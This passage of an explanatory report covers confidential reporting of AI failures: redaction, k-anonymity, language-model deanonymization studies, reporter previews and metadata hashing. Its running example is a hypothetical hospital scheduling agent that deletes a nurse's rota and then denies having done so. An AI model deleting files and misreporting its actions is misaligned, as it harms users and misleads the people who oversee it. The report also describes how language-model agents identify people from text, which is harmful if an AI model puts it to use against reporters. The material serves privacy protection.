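| Session number | Copied from the screen | Useful, risky | Leads the supplier to the log and to her account |
| Tools and permissions | Staff calendar and shared files, with power to delete | Useful | Narrows down the cause |
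| Transcript or screenshot | None | Useful, risky | May show names, shifts and reasons for absence |
| Reported or published elsewhere? | Told the IT desk; not published | Useful | Prevents duplicates and shows whether secrecy still helps |
| Recipients | Supplier and an incident database | Necessary | Gives the operator permission to forward it |

She can fill in most of the necessary fields with one click or a few words. She may have to ask the IT desk about the agent's permissions, but she can leave that field empty if she would rather not ask.

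The session number is the hardest detail to decide on. It would save the supplier a long search, but it could also identify the employee who made the report, and the non-profit's promise of confidentiality does not bind the supplier or its customer, her employer. If she is worried about reprisals, the non-profit can remove the number from the copy it forwards and give the supplier only the product, the date and the type of failure. The supplier will then have to search more of its logs, and it may delete the right one before finding it.

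## Removing identities from reports and transcripts

The session number could lead the hospital to the nurse, and so could her job, the product and the time of the failure. Whether an operator avoids learning who she is or learns her name and removes it later, it has to edit the report, because the text may identify her without naming her.

### Anonymous and confidential intake

Whether a system protects names affects which events people report as well as how many. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that some types of incident go under-reported when it doesn't. They also note that fear of reprisal can weaken a company's internal channel if the company must by law pass on reports with names attached.

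| | Anonymous | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to report | Suits people who would not trust the operator with a name | Depends on trust in the operator |
| Follow-up questions | Only if the reporter comes back, for example to a secure inbox | By phone or email |
| Verification | Similar reports, logs, or reproducing the failure | The same, plus questions and a check on the reporter's position |
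| Legal exposure | No name to hand over, though the text may give it away | A court may order the operator to reveal the name |

A two-minute call to the nurse might reveal that she had asked the agent to "clear" the old rota, which would point to a different likely cause. Wei and Heim suggest that some systems may benefit from making anonymity optional. An operator can also keep the reporter's name while it has questions and then destroy the record of the name. The main precedent for this is in aviation.

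### The aviation system

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the mountain on the same approach. They told their company, which warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines. NASA traces the origin of its Aviation Safety Reporting System, *ASRS*, to this failure. NASA has run the national system since April 1976 on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so that pilots don't have to report to the agency that could punish them.

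The top of each form is an identification strip with the reporter's name and address. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with data to December 2023, describes what happens to it:

1. NASA stamps the report with the date and time of receipt.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days, classify it and decide whether it needs fuller analysis. If it describes an urgent hazard, they can send out a warning without the reporter's identity.
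3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up anything uncertain.
4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter and erases its own record of the name, address and time stamp.
5. Reports chosen for fuller analysis go through a final check and enter a public database. NASA destroys the originals.

The five days cover only the first reading. The governing circular, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), requires NASA to remove identities "within a timely manner" but doesn't specify a number of days. Until NASA removes the identities, the report is confidential. Afterwards, it is meant to be anonymous even to NASA.

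The returned strip also serves as the reporter's receipt, which matters because of the system's limited immunity. The FAA may not use a report to NASA as evidence in enforcement, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
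- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing names. Any channel that makes similar exceptions has to explain them to people before they submit a report.

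NASA removes more than the reporter's name. The circular covers everyone mentioned in the report, and AVweb's *ASRS* adds that NASA also removes the names of organisations and deletes or generalises dates and times, so that nobody can identify a person from the details. Airports become "ZZZ", which is now an in-joke among pilots, according to AOPA's *Secret is safe*. Warnings do identify the airport, because it needs to know where the problem is to fix it. In 2023, for example, NASA issued a notice about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles without revealing who had reported them, and the airport agreed to enlarge them.

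In 2021 the FAA stated that no breach of confidentiality had occurred under NASA's management, and NASA had received more than two million reports by the end of 2023. Both agencies have an interest in saying this, and they might not hear about a manager who recognised a pilot in a published account. It is still a very good record for a system of that age and size.

A small operator would find NASA's process hard to copy because aviation experts edit the reports by hand. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, puts the annual contract at about $3 million and gives a forecast of roughly 126,000 aviation reports, or about $24 each. It also shows that airlines forward about 107,100 of these from their own reporting schemes, so the employer already has a report in 85 per cent of cases. In those cases, NASA's promise mainly protects the reporter from the regulator. The nurse, by contrast,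 is worried about her employer, and the non-profit has no power to grant her immunity from it.

NASA also relies on a federal regulation and two exemptions from freedom-of-information law to keep names private, and a non-profit would generally have no equivalent. The non-profit's best defence against a court order for a name is to have already destroyed it. It should do this on a fixed schedule published in advance, because destroying a name after a demand for it arrives could be an offence. It could reasonably erase contact details once the supplier has replied and the reviewers have no more questions, and after 60 days at the latest.

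### What to take out of an AI report

A pilot reporting a safety incident usually writes a short narrative, but an AI agent's transcript may contain every file the agent opened, so a reviewer has to check more kinds of material for identifying details.

Contact details should be removed from the report first and kept in a separate store that only the reviewers can open. A random number can link the details to the report until the operator deletes them. After that, the number should no longer link to any contact details, as with the control numbers on NASA's edited records.

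Credentials, such as passwords and API keys (codes that let a program use an account), appear in agent transcripts because agents use them to reach their tools. The reviewer should delete them completely and tell the reporter to have them cancelled, since at least one copy has already left the hospital.

*Direct identifiers* identify a person without any other information. They include names, email addresses, phone numbers and staff numbers, and the reviewer has to remove other people's as well as the reporter's. If a nurse reports an agent's mistake with a rota, the colleagues listed on it didn't choose to send the report, and a note explaining someone's absence may reveal an illness. Replacing names with consistent labels works better than blacking them out, because if "Nurse A" is the same person throughout, a reader can still see that the agent gave one person's shifts to another.

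Company secrets, such as the supplier's hidden instructions to the agent, are harder to remove because they may contain the cause of the failure. The supplier already has these instructions, so the non-profit can safely quote them to the supplier while leaving them out of anything it publishes. It should not send the hospital's contracts or patient records to anyone who doesn't need them.

Quasi-identifiers require the most judgement because each is harmless alone. Whether to remove one often depends on the reporter's relationship to the thing mentioned. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had their reviewers remove a company's name if the speaker had founded it but keep it if the speaker only worked there. The same rule would let a nurse mention a large hospital chain but not a ward that she runs.

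Reporters can remove some identifying details themselves before they send a report or transcript. Network addresses and hidden data in files can also identify people, and need to be handled separately.

### How many people fit the description

Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, sex and date of birth together single out about 87 per cent of Americans. *k-anonymity* measures this danger. A set of records is k-anonymous if every record shares its combination of such details, called quasi-identifiers, with at least *k* − 1 others. With *k* = 5, somebody who knows all of those details about a person will find at least five matching records, so a random guess among them has at most a one-in-five chance of being right.

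Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *RAT-Bench* that Britain's standard for health data is *k* = 5. They also cite a UN guideline that the risk of re-identification should not exceed 5 per cent, which corresponds to *k* = 20.

The definition counts records, but for a single report it is more useful to count the people who could have written it. Suppose the nurse's town has one hospital, with 140 nurses. If the report gives only the writer's job and town, any of the 140 could have written it. Naming the scheduling agent narrows the group to the nine who use it to make rotas. Adding the time, soon after 7 a.m. on the Tuesday, identifies the nurse, because no one else was using the agent then.

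Now suppose that 12 hospitals in the region use the agent in the same way, and that in each of them another 16 employees, such as doctors and porters, also make rotas with it. Generalising the details widens the group again:

| Job | Place | Product | Time | People who fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Town | Named | Tuesday, soon after 7 a.m. | 1 |
| Nurse | Town | Named | Week of the update | 9 |
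| Nurse | Region | Named | Tuesday, soon after 7 a.m. | 12 |
| Nurse | Region | Named | Week of the update | 108 |
| Hospital employee | Region | Named | Week of the update | 300 |

The second and third rows meet the British standard but not the UN one. The last row meets both and loses little that a developer needs. The supplier doesn't need to know that she is a nurse, and knowing the week is enough to connect the failure with Monday's update, although it makes the log harder to find. The product's name stays in every row because without it nobody can count similar reports or fix the fault.

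These numbers apply only if the person trying to identify her is a stranger. Her manager knows that a rota vanished that Tuesday and who complained to the IT desk about it. To the manager, the missing rota is a quasi-identifier, and the group has one member in every row. Generalising the form can't solve this. The non-profit could wait until it has several similar reports and publish only what they have in common, so the description fits many hospitals. If it wants to publish her case alone, it should tell her that her employer will probably recognise it.

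### What language models can work out from text

The table also does not cover the free-text description, where people reveal more than they realise. Matching such text to a person used to take a skilled investigator hours, but language models with web search can now do some of this work in minutes.

Studies of these attacks report *precision*, the share of the attacker's answers that are right, and *recall*, the share of all targets that the attacker correctly names. If an attacker offers names for 10 of 100 targets and gets 9 right, precision is 90 per cent and recall is 9 per cent.

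In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out the 24 scientists who had discussed published work and used a model to search for that work. The model's output rated seven matches as very high confidence, and Li checked these by hand and accepted six. Some of the works were dissertations, which have only one author, so a correct match identifies the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

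In several cases the scientist revealed little at first, and the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out the rest. A reviewer who calls the nurse back could easily draw out identifying details in the same way, so notes from the call need editing too. Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

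Li had no list of the right answers. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, avoided this problem by starting with people whose identities they knew. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the names and links, and gave an agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly (67 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision), at a cost of $1 to $4 a person.

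Their second experiment worked in the opposite direction, searching about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles. One model summarised what each user had revealed, a search found the 100 most similar accounts, and other models chose the best match and rated their confidence in it. At 99 per cent precision, this method found 45.1 per cent of the true matches, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older statistical method.

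People who had written more were much easier to identify. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users' two sets of posts by the films they discussed, recall was 3.1 per cent for users who discussed one film in both sets and 48.1 per cent for those who discussed ten or more. A three-sentence report is therefore much safer than a long transcript, and an operator should be wary of publishing several reports under one pseudonym.

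People who link to their LinkedIn pages make little effort to hide their identities. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for more careful writers, but argue that their precision figures should still apply.

Wen and Li tested newer models on 822 invented interviews, each based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identity. The five best set-ups named 47 to 48 per cent of these people. For the six strongest models, answers given with high confidence were correct 89 to 97 per cent of the time. Three models could name 15 to 28 per cent of the people without searching the web, from what they had learned in training.

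Everyone in that test had a public web page, so the figures are weak evidence about the average nurse. When Wen and Li tried to identify the interviewees in all 1,250 of the real Anthropic interviews, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. That is probably closer to the risk of a stranger identifying an ordinary reporter, though Wen and Li had no answer key and may have missed some matches. A security researcher with a blog and a well-known speciality is much easier to identify than someone who has published nothing.

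Wrong answers can also do harm. When the right name appeared in a model's search results but the model settled on a different answer, it named another specific person in 82 per cent of cases. An employer using such a tool could blame a nurse who had reported nothing.

### How much redaction tools miss

The two main kinds of automatic tools are older ones that look for set categories, such as names and phone numbers, and newer ones that ask a language model to remove whatever might identify someone. Krčo and colleagues tested 12 tools on texts written to contain personal details, including conversations with AI chatbots. Each text was about an invented person whose traits came from US census data, and included one direct identifier and five traits, such as occupation or date of birth. After a tool had edited the text, a language model tried to recover these details. Krčo and colleagues counted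 the person as re-identified if the model recovered the direct identifier, or enough traits to narrow the American population to fewer than five people.

The table gives the percentage re-identified for some of the tools.

| Tool | Details stated plainly | Details in an unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100 | 98 | 32 |
| Azure (Microsoft's paid service) | 22 | 33 | 21 |
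| Presidio (Microsoft's free tool) | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's redaction prompt | 26 | 58 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the same prompt | 37 | 72 | 21 |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44 | 69 | 28 |

The test used only people whose five traits would almost certainly single them out, so the rates would be lower for a random group, but the comparison between tools is still useful. Azure did best overall but also deleted a lot of harmless text. Presidio did much worse outside English. For plainly stated details, its re-identification rate rose from 48 per cent in English to 88 per cent in Spanish, while with GPT-4.1 it stayed at about 25 per cent in both. As the last column shows, no tool does much to hide traits that a model can infer from context.

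Small miss rates add up over a long document. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) gives 95 per cent recall (here, the share of identifiers that a tool catches) as a practical benchmark for clinical notes. If the nurse attached a rota with 20 names and the tool had an independent 95 per cent chance of catching each one, it would catch all 20 only 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). It would need about 99.7 per cent recall to keep the chance of missing any name below 5 per cent. *A Critical Appraisal* starts from the same 5 per cent and allows a higher figure where other safeguards are in place, so an operator can accept a weaker tool for a file that two researchers will read in a locked system than for one it puts on the web.

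Even if every name were removed, the remaining details could still identify the person. Wen and Li ran Presidio on 143 of their interviews, in each of which at least one of 12 model set-ups had already identified the interviewee. Presidio changed 0.42 per cent of the characters. The average success rate fell only from 75 to 62 per cent, and at least one set-up still identified the person in 85 per cent of the interviews. The clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a span of years.

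Two other methods did better. Wen and Li trained a small model to find the phrases that attackers had relied on. Deleting those phrases reduced the attackers' average success rate to 35 per cent while changing 2.6 per cent of the text. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34 per cent, but false details in a safety report may lead a developer to investigate something that never happened. They also didn't always fool the attackers, some of whom dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors.

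Screenshots are even harder to redact. *LeakageBench* (2026) tested redaction on images of 500 document pages, and even the best system left critical personal details on 96.8 per cent of the pages that contained any. The business documents it tested are denser than most screenshots, but the non-profit would still do better to ask the nurse to type out the relevant lines.

An operator also has to consider where the tool runs. Sending a raw report to a commercial model for redaction discloses it to another company, which might be the developer the report is about. A small model on the operator's own computer avoids this, although in Krčo and colleagues' test the small Llama model was noticeably worse than GPT-4.1. When NASA invited comments on its system in 2025, one person proposed using language models to summarise reports, while another warned that automated processing without guaranteed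 anonymity would probably harm safety.

For now, a person has to read any free text before the non-profit releases it. The non-profit has 19,200 minutes of reviewer time a month for its 1,000 reports. If reviewers spend 4 minutes sorting each report and release only structured fields (product, week, type of failure) for most of them, they have 15,200 minutes left, or about two and a half hours for each of the 100 reports whose text is worth passing on. A tool can make the first pass so that the reviewer can concentrate on who might recognise the story.

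### When too little is left to reproduce the failure

After redaction, the nurse's report might say that a hospital employee's scheduling agent deleted a rota in the week of an update and then denied it. A supplier could reasonably reply that it can do nothing with that. The redaction may even have removed evidence of the cause. For example, if two nurses on the rota had the same surname and the agent deleted the file while trying to merge their entries, replacing their names with "Nurse A" and "Nurse B" would hide what went wrong.

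A reporting channel can give different readers different versions. The public gets the most general account, the supplier gets the technical details, and a few approved researchers can read the transcript on the operator's own system without taking a copy. Similarly, Wen and Li have not released their interviews but plan to let researchers run tests through a hosted service with controlled access. Tiers work only if each reader keeps to the terms, and the supplier has a commercial reason to please the hospital. The nurse should therefore be able to choose how far each version goes.

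The operator can also write a synthetic reconstruction that invents a new rota and staff but keeps whatever might have caused the failure, such as the shared surname. Thirty people who tried to tell Wen and Li's invented interviews from real ones were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. But models could still name about half of the people behind the invented interviews, because the text kept true facts about them. A safe reconstruction therefore has to drop every real detail that plays no part in the failure. The operator should then label it as a reconstruction and check that the agent still fails on it.

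The non-profit can try to reproduce the failure itself by opening a test account, loading the invented rota, giving the agent the same permissions and repeating the nurse's request. Reproducing the failure is the best outcome because it produces a new transcript with its own session number, and the supplier can have all of it without learning anything about the nurse or her hospital.

This takes many attempts when failures are rare. If the agent deletes the file in a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance of at least one deletion in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure that happens 2 per cent of the time, 50 attempts give a 64 per cent chance and 150 give 95 per cent. The non-profit could automate the attempts, but it could hardly do this for every report, and some products are available only to hospitals. The supplier may also have changed the agent since the update, so 150 attempts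 without a deletion would not prove the nurse wrong. It makes sense to save this work for failures that several people have reported, or for a single report serious enough to justify the time.

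## Showing reporters what will be sent

A reviewer can take the names out of the nurse's report but may not know, as she does, which of the remaining details her manager would recognise. A *preview* is a screen that shows her exactly what the form will send, or what the operator will publish, while she can still change it. She can remove details that automatic redaction has missed and correct mistakes, such as picking the wrong product from a list, which would send the report to the wrong company. The preview also makes her consent more meaningful, because she has seen the contents of any file she agrees to share.

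### What the preview has to show

The preview should run on the reporter's own device. If the form uploads a transcript before displaying it, the operator already has anything the reporter then deletes. Two studies show that local processing is practical. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of users of the chatbot service Character.AI, used a browser extension that let participants read and redact their chat logs on their own computers before submitting them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) ran a script in each participant's browser that removed names and email addresses before upload. The script could not reliably remove mentions of workplaces, life events or other people, so a person still has to check for those.

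The screen must display the data itself, including attachments and any fields that software has added, not just a summary such as "your conversation and some technical information". The ChatGPT histories that 300 people donated for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) came with conversation and message numbers, the time of each message and the model used. Other files in the same export could include the person's phone number, past ratings of answers and uploaded images. Someone who had only seen the chat window might not expect any of this.

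Bug-reporting tools have long had the same difficulty, since much of what they send is technical data. Google's instructions for Google Feedback, which collects bug reports across the company's products, describe a fairly good solution. Users can black out parts of a screenshot, read the report before sending it and look it up later. The tool lists what it adds, including the user's email address, browser extensions and the page's HTML structure. But the list ends with "additional product data", which could be almost anything, and the instructions don't explain whether the HTML still contains words that the user blacked out in the screenshot.

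The preview should also show separately what the operator will keep, what the developer will receive and what the public will see. The reporter needs to consent to each one. The nurse may be happy for the non-profit to store her report and forward it to the supplier, but not to publish it.

The nurse should be able to delete any single item and still send the report, which should record that she removed something. CANDOR, the system described in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026), lets people choose which types of data and which dates to donate. It stores those choices with the data, so researchers can tell withheld information from information that never existed. Without that record, a supplier might mistake a gap in the nurse's transcript for a fault in the agent.

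Finally, the operator should either send any later change to the reporter for approval or describe it in advance. If every change needed approval, many reports would be held up waiting for a reply. In *AccessShare* (2024), blind participants in a study decided whether the researchers could release their data. Only two replied to the email asking for consent. Eight others gave their answer aloud in a later session, and three who skipped that session never replied. One participant wanted to release everything except certain photographs, a choice that a single yes-or-no question would not have allowed.

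The non-profit could therefore state on the preview that its reviewers may remove names and make dates and places more general, and promise to ask before making any other change. If the reporter doesn't answer, the reviewers should not make that change. The preview also has to work with a screen reader, so coloured highlighting can't be the only sign that a detail is risky.

### How people use the chance to edit

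The best evidence on showing reporters what will be sent comes from data donation, in which people download their records from an online platform and give them to researchers. Wedel and Ohme (2026), in *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, invited 2,318 people in Germany to donate data from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Donors could search their records and delete any of them before sending. In the first round, 40 of the 297 donors (13 per cent) deleted something. In the second round, six months later, 17 of 162 (10 per cent) did.

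Donors who edited a category of their Facebook data, such as their list of friends, removed 80 per cent of it on average. They were more likely to remove things they could read, such as comments, searches and usernames, than bare links. Nobody removed any of their TikTok viewing history, which appeared as times and web addresses, although anyone who opened the links could see what the person had watched.

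If reporters behaved like the first-round donors, about 130 of the non-profit's 1,000 monthly reporters would delete something. Some of the other 870 might not have noticed or understood that they could. In *Meaningful informed consent*, Groot Kormelink, Houwing and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to think aloud while donating data, and most overlooked or misunderstood the option to search and delete. An operator that offers a preview therefore can't assume that a reporter who deletes nothing has approved every line.

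Even careful readers miss much of what a text reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 Americans to judge what a language model could infer about a person from short texts, and the participants did only slightly better than chance. When participants rewrote the texts to prevent these inferences, they succeeded in 28 per cent of cases. They paraphrased most often, which was the least effective method. Making a detail more general or ambiguous worked better. For example, if the nurse has written that a named colleague is "having surgery", changing this to "having an operation" would not protect the colleague, but "a colleague was away" would, and it would still explain the request.

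A preview is more useful if it highlights risky details. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. One group could not edit the transcript afterwards, another could edit it freely, and a third could edit it with help from a language model that flagged identifying details and suggested a placeholder or a more general phrase. The suggestions led people to remove more identifying details without making their answers less clear or relevant. Free editing alone sometimes led people to add new personal details. All three groups felt about equally in control, so asking reporters whether they feel protected is a poor way to test whether a preview protects them.

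The highlighting need not expose the report to another company. *Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a browser extension with 12 ChatGPT users. The extension highlights personal details in a message before the user sends it, and the user can replace each one, generalise it or undo the change. One version ran on a small model that works on a home computer and another on GPT-4o. The GPT-4o version caught more, but users liked the two about equally. They cared most that the tool caught everything, and preferred too many highlights to too few. However, Wang and colleagues' participants outperformed the extension at preventing inferences. A shared hospital computer also may not be able to run even the small model. Simple rules for highlighting names, numbers and addresses would be a reasonable fallback.

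### Whether a preview puts people off

Nobody seems to have measured this for reports of AI failures. In the closest experiment, *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026), people in Switzerland questioned a chatbot about upcoming votes and were then asked to donate the conversation for training an open-source model. Half of them first had to answer four questions about how much to share, for what purposes, where to store it and for how long. These questions made no significant difference to how many people agreed to donate or how many dropped out of the study. Of the 205 people in the final analysis, 91.7 per cent agreed to donate. But people who had the controls used them to restrict what could happen to their data.

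That result supports asking separately about storing, forwarding and publishing, but it doesn't prove that a preview deters no one. So many people agreed that the experiment had little room to detect an effect. Most had also volunteered or been paid to take part in a study, whereas the nurse is at the end of a shift. The donation was also simulated, so no one's data was sent.

The non-profit could run its own trial by randomly showing reporters either a short preview with expandable sections or a full one. If 1,000 people a month reached the preview and about 80 per cent submitted, one month would usually be enough to detect a difference in submission rates of roughly 7 percentage points, and four months a difference of 3.5.

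### The feedback buttons in Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

Many people first report a bad answer using the button underneath it. The table summarises what the companies say these buttons send.

| Button or command | What it attaches | What the company tells users | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: thumbs up or down | The whole conversation and the user's style preferences | Anthropic may use it for research and training | Up to 5 years |
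| Claude Code: feedback command | The full conversation, including code | Anthropic may use it to improve its products | 5 years |
| Claude Code: request after a rating | Transcripts and the raw session log | Nothing goes without a "Yes"; no use in training | Up to 6 months |
| ChatGPT: thumbs up or down | The whole conversation | OpenAI may train on it, even after an opt-out | Not stated |
| Codex: feedback command | Logs or diagnostics | Prompts ask about including them | Not stated |
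| Gemini: good or bad response | The conversation; uploaded files if the user includes them | Staff review it and Google may use it to develop its models | Up to 3 years |

Clicking thumbs up or down on one answer usually sends the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says this feedback leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied it into the chat. Anthropic also separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. On business plans, an organisation's owner can switch the button off, so an employee may be unable to report a failure this way.

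Giving feedback can also override a user's earlier privacy choice. OpenAI may train on a conversation the user has rated even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. ChatGPT's feedback form does include a notice that OpenAI may train on the chat.

Google's rule is more surprising. *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* warns that feedback includes the associated conversation. But according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its accompanying questions and answers, if people have turned off the setting that saves their activity, their feedback also includes the last 24 hours of their chats, along with any files and connected-app data in them. Someone annoyed by one bad answer is unlikely to read the privacy notice before complaining, and could send a whole day's conversations without knowing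 it.

Coding agents offer more choice. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* describes prompts about including logs or diagnostics. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, rating a session in Claude Code sends only the rating, and the software then asks separately whether Anthropic may see the transcript. This is a good model for getting separate consent, but not for showing users what will be sent. The software removes API keys and access tokens that match known patterns, but uploads everything else unchanged, including source code and file contents. The raw log may also contain things the user never saw on the screen.

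None of the three companies describes a way for chatbot users to delete part of a conversation before sending it as feedback. This matters less than it would for an outside operator, because the company already holds the conversation, but sending feedback may still give more people access to the text and let the company keep it for years longer. Someone who wants to share less can copy the relevant messages into a separate report.

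### The nurse's preview, before and after editing

Suppose the nurse, who originally attached no transcript, now adds a four-message transcript exported from the scheduling agent. The second column shows the preview as it first appears, and the other three show what each audience gets after she edits it.

| Item | Before editing | Non-profit keeps | Supplier receives | Public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
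| Contact details | Private email address | The address, for 60 days at most | Nothing | Nothing |
| Product | Name of the agent | Name | Name | Name |
| Time of failure | Tuesday, soon after 7 a.m. | Tuesday, soon after 7 a.m. | Tuesday | Week of the update |
| Description | Asked it to change the rota because Jane Ellis is having surgery; it deleted the file and denied it | Same, but "a colleague was away" | Same as the non-profit's version | Deleted a rota and denied it |
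| Session number | Copied from the screen | Number | Nothing | Nothing |
| Transcript | Four messages naming two colleagues | Messages with "Nurse A" and "Nurse B" | A reviewer's summary | Nothing |
| File name | Includes the hospital and ward | "Transcript" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Fields inside the file | Her account name, message numbers and exact times | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The reporter had left the hospital and ward blank on the form, but the file name would have revealed both. The supplier could have used the message numbers to find her conversation even without the session number. It could also have searched its logs for the exact words of the transcript, so it receives only a summary. The reviewer writes this summary after the reporter has sent her report, so the preview includes a note that the non-profit will show her the summary before forwarding it.

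The preview should also mention that the non-profit's server may record her network address by itself, since that information never passes through the form.

### Why previews fail

At 250 words a minute, a 20,000-word agent transcript takes 80 minutes to read. Few reporters will do that, so showing them the whole file does little except give the operator an excuse if a name gets through. Wedel and Ohme warn that the volume of donated data makes truly informed consent hard to achieve. A better default is to include only the messages around the failure (in the nurse's case, her request, the deletion and the denial) and let the reporter add earlier ones. The excerpt may leave out the cause, but the supplier can look for it in its own log if the reporter agrees to share the session number.

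A short preview can still omit fields. This tends to happen when separate code builds the preview and the report, and a programmer later adds a field only to the report. The operator can prevent this by generating both from the same file. It can also submit a test report after every software update and check that the server received only what the preview displayed. Attachments need a separate check, because a photograph may record where it was taken and a spreadsheet may have hidden columns.

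Defaults matter because many people don't change them. In May 2024, Google's feedback form for Gemini included the last image a user had uploaded unless the user chose to leave it out. Under Google's later instructions, files are sent only if the user adds them. The non-profit should likewise leave the boxes for forwarding and publishing unticked by default, and treat an unticked box as a refusal. It will forward fewer reports, but it will be able to show that each reporter agreed.

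### Withdrawing a report

People may want to delete a report after sending it, but measures that protect their identity can make this impossible. Participants in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) donated their ChatGPT histories on the understanding that the histories could not be deleted later, because the researchers kept no link between a person and a file. Google likewise keeps reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, because they are no longer connected to an account.

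A withdrawal code avoids part of this problem. The form shows the nurse a long random code once, and the non-profit stores only a scrambled version, which it can use to check the code but not to recover it. Anyone who has the code can later withdraw the report without giving a name. But if the nurse saved the code on a work computer, it would be evidence that she had sent the report.

Before the non-profit forwards the report, it can delete every copy. Afterwards, it can delete its own copy and ask the supplier and the incident database to delete theirs, but it can't force them to unless they agreed beforehand. It can remove a published account from its website, but it can't delete copies other people have saved.

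The simplest safeguard is a delay before the non-profit forwards each report. If the delay is seven days, the nurse can withdraw a report completely during that week, and a supplier that keeps its logs for 30 days still has about three weeks to find the relevant log. An urgent hazard might justify forwarding a report sooner. The preview should state the waiting period, the exception and what the non-profit can no longer undo once the period ends.

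## Handling the data the system records by itself

When the nurse opens the form, the non-profit's server receives her network address, some details of her browser and the time, and most servers log all three by default. Later, software adds a spam score to her report and reviewers add notes. All of this is *internal metadata*, meaning anything the operator holds about a report beyond its content. Even if a reviewer removes every identifying detail from her description, the non-profit might still be able to identify her from this metadata.

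The table lists the data the non-profit is likely to accumulate. The deletion periods are judgements, chosen to fit the seven-day delay before forwarding and the 60-day limit on contact details.

| Item | Needed for | What it can reveal | Who sees it | Delete | In public export? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Delivering the page, stopping floods of reports | The hospital, or her home connection | Nobody | At once, keeping a keyed hash for a day | No |
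| Browser details | Fixing display faults | Her device, in combination | Technical staff | Within a day | No |
| Exact time of receipt | Running the seven-day delay | A match with the hospital's network logs | Reviewers | After seven days, keeping the week | Week only |
| Session or conversation number | Finding the log, verifying the report | Her account | Reviewers; the supplier if she agrees | When the supplier has replied, or after 60 days | No |
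| Metadata in files | Rarely anything | Names, employer, device, location | Nobody | Before upload | No |
| Duplicate links | Counting one failure once | That two reports share an author or a ward | Reviewers | When the count is final | Corrected total only |
| Spam score | Sorting the queue | How to get past the filter | Reviewers | 30 days after the decision | No |
| Reviewers' notes | Remembering what was checked | Names, phone calls, guesses about the reporter | Reviewers | With the contact details | No |

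If the nurse sends a second report in March and a reviewer links it to the first as a duplicate, anyone who identifies her from one report has identified her in both. Notes often contain something worth keeping, such as the fact that two staff shared a surname. The reviewer should add that to the report itself, in general terms, before the notes are deleted.

### Hashing network and email addresses

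Operators often replace a network address with a *hash*, a fixed-length code that a mathematical function computes from the address. The same address always produces the same code, so the operator can see that 40 reports came from one connection. People often assume that a hash hides the address because nobody can run the function backwards.

Hashing an IP address doesn't hide it, because an attacker can hash every possible address and look for a match. IPv4, the older and still common type, has 2^32 possible addresses, or about 4.3 billion. At a billion guesses a second, which a single good graphics card can exceed, trying them all takes about 4.3 seconds. Newer IPv6 addresses are far too numerous to try them all, but an attacker who suspects that a report came from a particular hospital only has to try that hospital's addresses.

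Salting, which adds a different random value to each address before hashing, helps very little if the salts are stored in the same database as the hashes. The attacker then needs up to 4.3 seconds per report instead of 4.3 seconds in total, or about 72 minutes for the non-profit's 1,000 monthly reports. EthicsPortal, which sells reporting software, calls a SHA-256 hash of the reporter's address "not reversible" on its *Security* page. That could be true only if the calculation also includes a secret.

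A *keyed hash*, also called a message authentication code or MAC, adds such a secret. Stibbe's *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines* explains that the key makes it stronger than a simple hash. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. However, anyone who obtains the key can again try every IPv4 address in 4.3 seconds. The non-profit should therefore generate a new key each day, hold it only in the server's memory, keep it out of backups and destroy it at midnight. After that, not even the non-profit can test whether a particular address sent a report. One day is long enough for rate limiting, the main use of these codes.

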